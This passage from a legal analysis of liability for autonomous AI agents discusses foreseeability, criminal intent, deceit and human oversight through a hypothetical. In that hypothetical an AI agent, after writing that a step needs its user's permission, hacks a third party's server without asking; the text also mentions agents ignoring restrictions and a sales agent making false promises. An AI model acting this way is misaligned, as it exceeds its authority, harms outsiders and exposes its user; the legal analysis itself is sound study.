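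Yao adds that a broad foreseeability test can show that somebody owed a duty but can't divide the blame. If everyone knows that agents sometimes ignore restrictions, then Y, the model developer and the architects all knew it, and a court would still have to compare what each of them could have done. Kolt doubts that foreseeability is a suitable limit at all for such unpredictable systems. But without some limit, companies could not estimate their liability and insurers could not easily price the coverage.

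### Intent when nobody wrote the choice

Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic hacking offence only if they intend to gain access and know that the access is unauthorised. If Alice had told the agent to hack Z, a court would treat the agent as her tool and judge her by that instruction. But she had told it to ask first, and nobody at Y or the model developer knew what it was doing, so nobody would be guilty of the offence.

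The UK panel reached a similar conclusion about deceit. A chatbot's false statement can amount to deceit only if the developer or user intended the chatbot to say something false, or was reckless about whether the statement was true, and intended someone to believe it. According to A&O Shearman, it can be enough that people were sufficiently involved in setting the AI's goals and limits, even if nobody reviewed each message. A company that told an AI sales agent to promise customers whatever they wanted to hear could not defend itself by showing that no employee had read the false messages.

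The best argument for going further rests on the agent's written reasoning. If a human assistant had written that a step needed Alice's permission and then taken it without asking, a court would readily call the act deliberate. It seems odd to ignore the same words when software produces them. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whose article Kolt cites, argue that the law can judge AI agents by objective standards or ascribe intentions to them, and that using an AI agent instead of a person should not reduce the care people owe.

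This works for compensation, which often depends on objective standards anyway. It would be unfair in criminal law, because a court could convict Alice of something she had tried to prevent. The written reasoning is also doubtful evidence, since it may not show what produced the decision.

The majority in Quoine's case looked to the programmer's knowledge, but no programmer wrote this agent's choice. A court could still use part of that approach by asking what people learned while the agent was running. If Y's assistants had been breaking into servers for a month, and managers had read about it in the logs and done nothing, a court could reasonably say that Y knew. This might encourage companies not to read their logs, so courts would also have to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

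### Supervision that is too fast for a person

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people can't intervene before it is complete. Kolt quotes this warning and argues that ordinary monitoring may fail for agents that work at great speed and scale. Alice couldn't intervene in time either, because she was in bed.

One view is that she should answer for the result anyway. She scheduled the task for midnight, knew she would be asleep, and gets the benefit. If users bear no responsibility, they have little reason to limit what their agents can do. The opposing view is that people delegate tasks so that they don't have to watch. Frequent requests for approval don't solve this, because people start approving them without reading, as Citigroup's trader did with 711 warnings.

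IMDA's group suggested graduated oversight, in which the agent handles routine steps alone and a person approves the important ones. This is sensible, but it can fail as it does in the hypothetical, where the agent correctly classified the hack as important and then went ahead without approval. Graduated oversight therefore needs something other than the agent to enforce it, and only Y or a business deployer is well placed to provide that.

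Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. Among other things, an agent would have to check its actions against the limits it was given and keep a log for investigators. If courts adopted this standard, they could ask whether Y had built an agent that stops when nobody answers, instead of whether Alice should have been awake. Pinsent Masons quotes the UK panel's view that liability depends partly on the supervision that "should have been exercised", which is compatible with this approach.

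But stopping is not always safe. If Alice's agent had waited until morning, she would at worst have missed a class. An agent that manages a hospital's oxygen supply might cause a death by waiting for permission, so the hospital would need someone awake to give it.
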